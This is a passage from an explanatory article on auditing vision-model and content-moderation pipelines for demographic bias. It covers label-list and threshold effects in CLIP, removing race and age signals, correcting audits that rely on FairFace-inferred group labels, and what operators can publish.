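| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

Adding one word to the label list cut the error rate for young children by almost nine-tenths without any retraining. An auditor should therefore test with the exact label list of the live system, and repeat the test whenever that list changes. Adding a harmless label wouldn't help with every filter. The CLIP-distance filter that Leu and colleagues tested flags a picture that is close enough to any one of 17 forbidden concepts, even if the picture is closer to a harmless one.

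The threshold for assigning labels can also affect which differences between groups appear. The same researchers gave CLIP photographs of members of the US Congress and a list of 300 occupations. With a threshold of 4%, the top labels for both sexes included "lawmaker" and "legislator". With a threshold of 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. CLIP had identified the gender of every member correctly, so a test of gender classification accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

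*Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (2023) criticises the original study for covering few tasks and datasets, but other researchers have repeated it on later models. *DataComp* (2023) repeated it on the FairFace and UTKFace datasets, with crime-related and non-human labels in separate lists. No group received non-human labels more than 0.1% of the time, but the models gave crime-related labels to a significant share of people.

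*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) used studio portraits from the Chicago Face Database to compare two CLIP-style models, one trained on 400 million captioned web images and the other on about two billion. The models labelled each portrait from a list whose only harmless option was "human being". The share of Black women labelled "criminal" rose from 21.2% with the smaller training set to 41.3% with the larger one, while the share of all portraits labelled "human being" fell from 18.6% to 9.4%. People rarely caption a portrait "human being", so the "criminal" figures are inflated, but this can't explain the rise. A later study of 14 models, as summarised in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), found that more data raised the probability of "criminal" for Black and Latino men by 65% and 69% in some large models and lowered it in some smaller ones. A team that upgrades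 to a bigger model can't assume that the problem will shrink or grow, so it has to run the test again.

### Removing the signal

If the pipeline uses a race, gender or age label, the auditor can compare recall and false positive rates for each group with and without the label. For a fair test, the team should retrain the detector without the label rather than blank it in the existing detector, which wasn't trained on blank labels. The team should then reset the threshold so that the retrained detector flags as many posts as before, since a change in strictness could otherwise look like a change in fairness.

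Removing race and gender tags from a hateful-meme detector would probably cost little, judging by the experiments described earlier. Age is different. Take 100,000 pictures whose sexual-content score falls between the strict threshold for minors and the looser one for adults, and suppose 2,000 of them show minors. With the error rates of OpenAI's under-18 classifier for Sora, the choices are:

| | Minors' pictures left up | Adults' pictures removed |
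|---|---|---|
| Age signal chooses the rule | 43 | 2,575 |
| Strict rule for everyone | 0 | 98,000 |
| Adult rule for everyone | 2,000 | 0 |

*Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) uses a theoretical model of bank lending to show that ignoring a group label doesn't always help the group. In the model, the same fact about an applicant means different things in two groups. A bank that isn't allowed to consider the group can't tell good borrowers from bad ones, so it lends to nobody, and both groups and the bank lose. The bank in the model knows each applicant's group for certain, whereas a face classifier's labels are estimates.

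A gap between groups may remain after the race or gender label is removed, because the network still receives the image. The auditor should therefore repeat the paired test on the version without the label.

### When the FairFace model assigns the groups

Platforms seldom know the race or gender of the people in uploads, so an auditor may use the FairFace model to classify them. The model's mistakes then distort the audit. Suppose two groups have 100,000 harmless posts each, and the pipeline wrongly removes 2% of group A's and 6% of group B's. The model labels 90% of group A and 80% of group B correctly. If it assigns every post to one of the two groups and its errors are unrelated to removals, the audit would find removal rates of about 2.7% and 5.6%, which understates the gap.

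| | Really A | Really B | Posts removed | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled A | 90,000 | 20,000 | 1,800 + 1,200 = 3,000 | 3,000 / 110,000 = 2.7% |
| Labelled B | 10,000 | 80,000 | 200 + 4,800 = 5,000 | 5,000 / 90,000 = 5.6% |

Each label covers a mixture of the two groups, so the measured gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.8.

An auditor who knows how often the model gives each label to each group can undo this. That table of rates is called a confusion matrix. It first gives the true group sizes, because only two groups of 100,000 would produce 110,000 A labels at these accuracies. The removal counts then give two equations, where *a* and *b* are the true removal rates:

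90,000a + 20,000b = 3,000

10,000a + 80,000b = 5,000

Multiplying the second equation by nine and subtracting the first leaves 700,000b = 42,000, so *b* is 6% and *a* is 2%.

The method fails if the matrix comes from the wrong pictures. An auditor who assumed 95% accuracy for both groups, based on clean portraits, would calculate rates of 2.6% and 5.75%, a gap of 3.15 points, which is still well short of 4.

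The correction also fails if mislabelled people have a different removal rate from the rest of their group. The equations are correct only if a person from group B whom the model labels A still faces B's removal rate of 6%. But a filter may react to the same facial features as the FairFace model, and treat that person like someone from group A. Suppose removal depends only on the label, at 2.7% for everyone labelled A and 5.6% for everyone labelled B. The auditor would see the same counts, but the true rates would be 3.0% for group A and 5.0% for group B. The correction would double this 2-point gap to 4 points.

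*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) analyses this problem for lenders, who often may not ask applicants their race. US regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses. In one of the paper's examples, 70 people from group A and 30 from group B live in a rich neighbourhood, while 30 from group A and 70 from group B live in a poor one. The bank approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one, so the true gap is 70% − 30% = 40 points. An auditor who assigns race by neighbourhood measures 100 points. In a second example, where the bank favours group B within each neighbourhood, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 46. Inferred labels can therefore exaggerate a gap as well as shrink it.

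Chen and colleagues propose counting each person partly in every group, in proportion to the probability that the person belongs to it:

estimated rate for group A = sum of (probability of A × outcome) / sum of (probability of A)

The outcome is 1 for a removed post and 0 for one that stayed up. The estimate is right in large samples if the probabilities are accurate and, among people with the same probability, the outcome doesn't depend on their true group. In the example above, it gives removal rates of 3.0% and 5.0%. Those rates are correct if the filter reacts to the features behind the label. If the filter instead treats mislabelled people like the rest of their own group, the estimated gap of 2 percentage points is half the true gap.

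They tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications with self-reported race. Assigning each applicant to one race by neighbourhood overestimated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while the weighted method underestimated them. Raising the probability required to classify an applicant made the overestimate worse, and going from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, assigning a single race could err in either direction, so an auditor can't assume that the true gap lies between the two estimates.

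The auditor can check which assumption holds by having people label several hundred removed and several hundred kept posts from the harmless sample. If the FairFace model is equally accurate on removed and kept posts for each group, the confusion matrix correction is sound. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* includes a similar check, done before using the model to study how emotion words change generated faces. The model correctly identified at least 97% of the women and men for every emotion, and it confused Asian and White faces at most 2% of the time. The researchers concluded that its errors were unlikely to explain the shifts they found.

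No correction can make up for very poor group labels. With two groups of equal size, the true gap is the measured gap divided by a number that shrinks as the labels get closer to random guesses. If the model labeled 55% of each group correctly, that number would be 0.1, and the correction would make any random error in the measured gap ten times as large. The FairFace model mislabels most Latino faces, so people should assign that label by hand.

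### What an operator can do with the results

Dropping the signal is the simplest response, and it is the best one when the ablation (the test with the signal removed) shows little loss and a narrower false positive gap. Race tags in a meme detector are a good candidate for removal, but an under-18 signal is not, unless the operator is willing to apply the same rule to everyone.

An operator can also keep the classifier but use it only for offline measurement, where a wrong label can't lead to anyone's post being removed. The operator then has to keep the labels out of the live system, where engineers may be tempted to reuse them, and in the EU has to meet the legal conditions for bias audits.

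Posts that cross the threshold only with the label, or only without it, are good candidates for human review. If they made up 0.5% of a million daily posts, reviewers would receive 5,000 more a day. Amazon told The Guardian that its image service only returns labels for human moderators to evaluate, but a customer can skip human review. Reviewers also see the faces and may share the software's biases, so the auditor should include them in the paired test and send the two versions of each picture to different people.

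Publishing error rates by group lets outsiders check the operator's account. When the Guardian journalists asked about their results, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer replied that initial results didn't suggest more false positives for women, but the article gives no figures from the company. The page that had let anyone test a picture in a browser had also changed to require an account and some code. Useful figures would include the number of posts in each group, the margin of error, the threshold, and whether people or software assigned the groups. Operators have a reason to hold back some detail on missed abuse, because showing which groups' attackers usually get through would help the attackers. False positive rates carry little such risk, so an operator could publish them in full.
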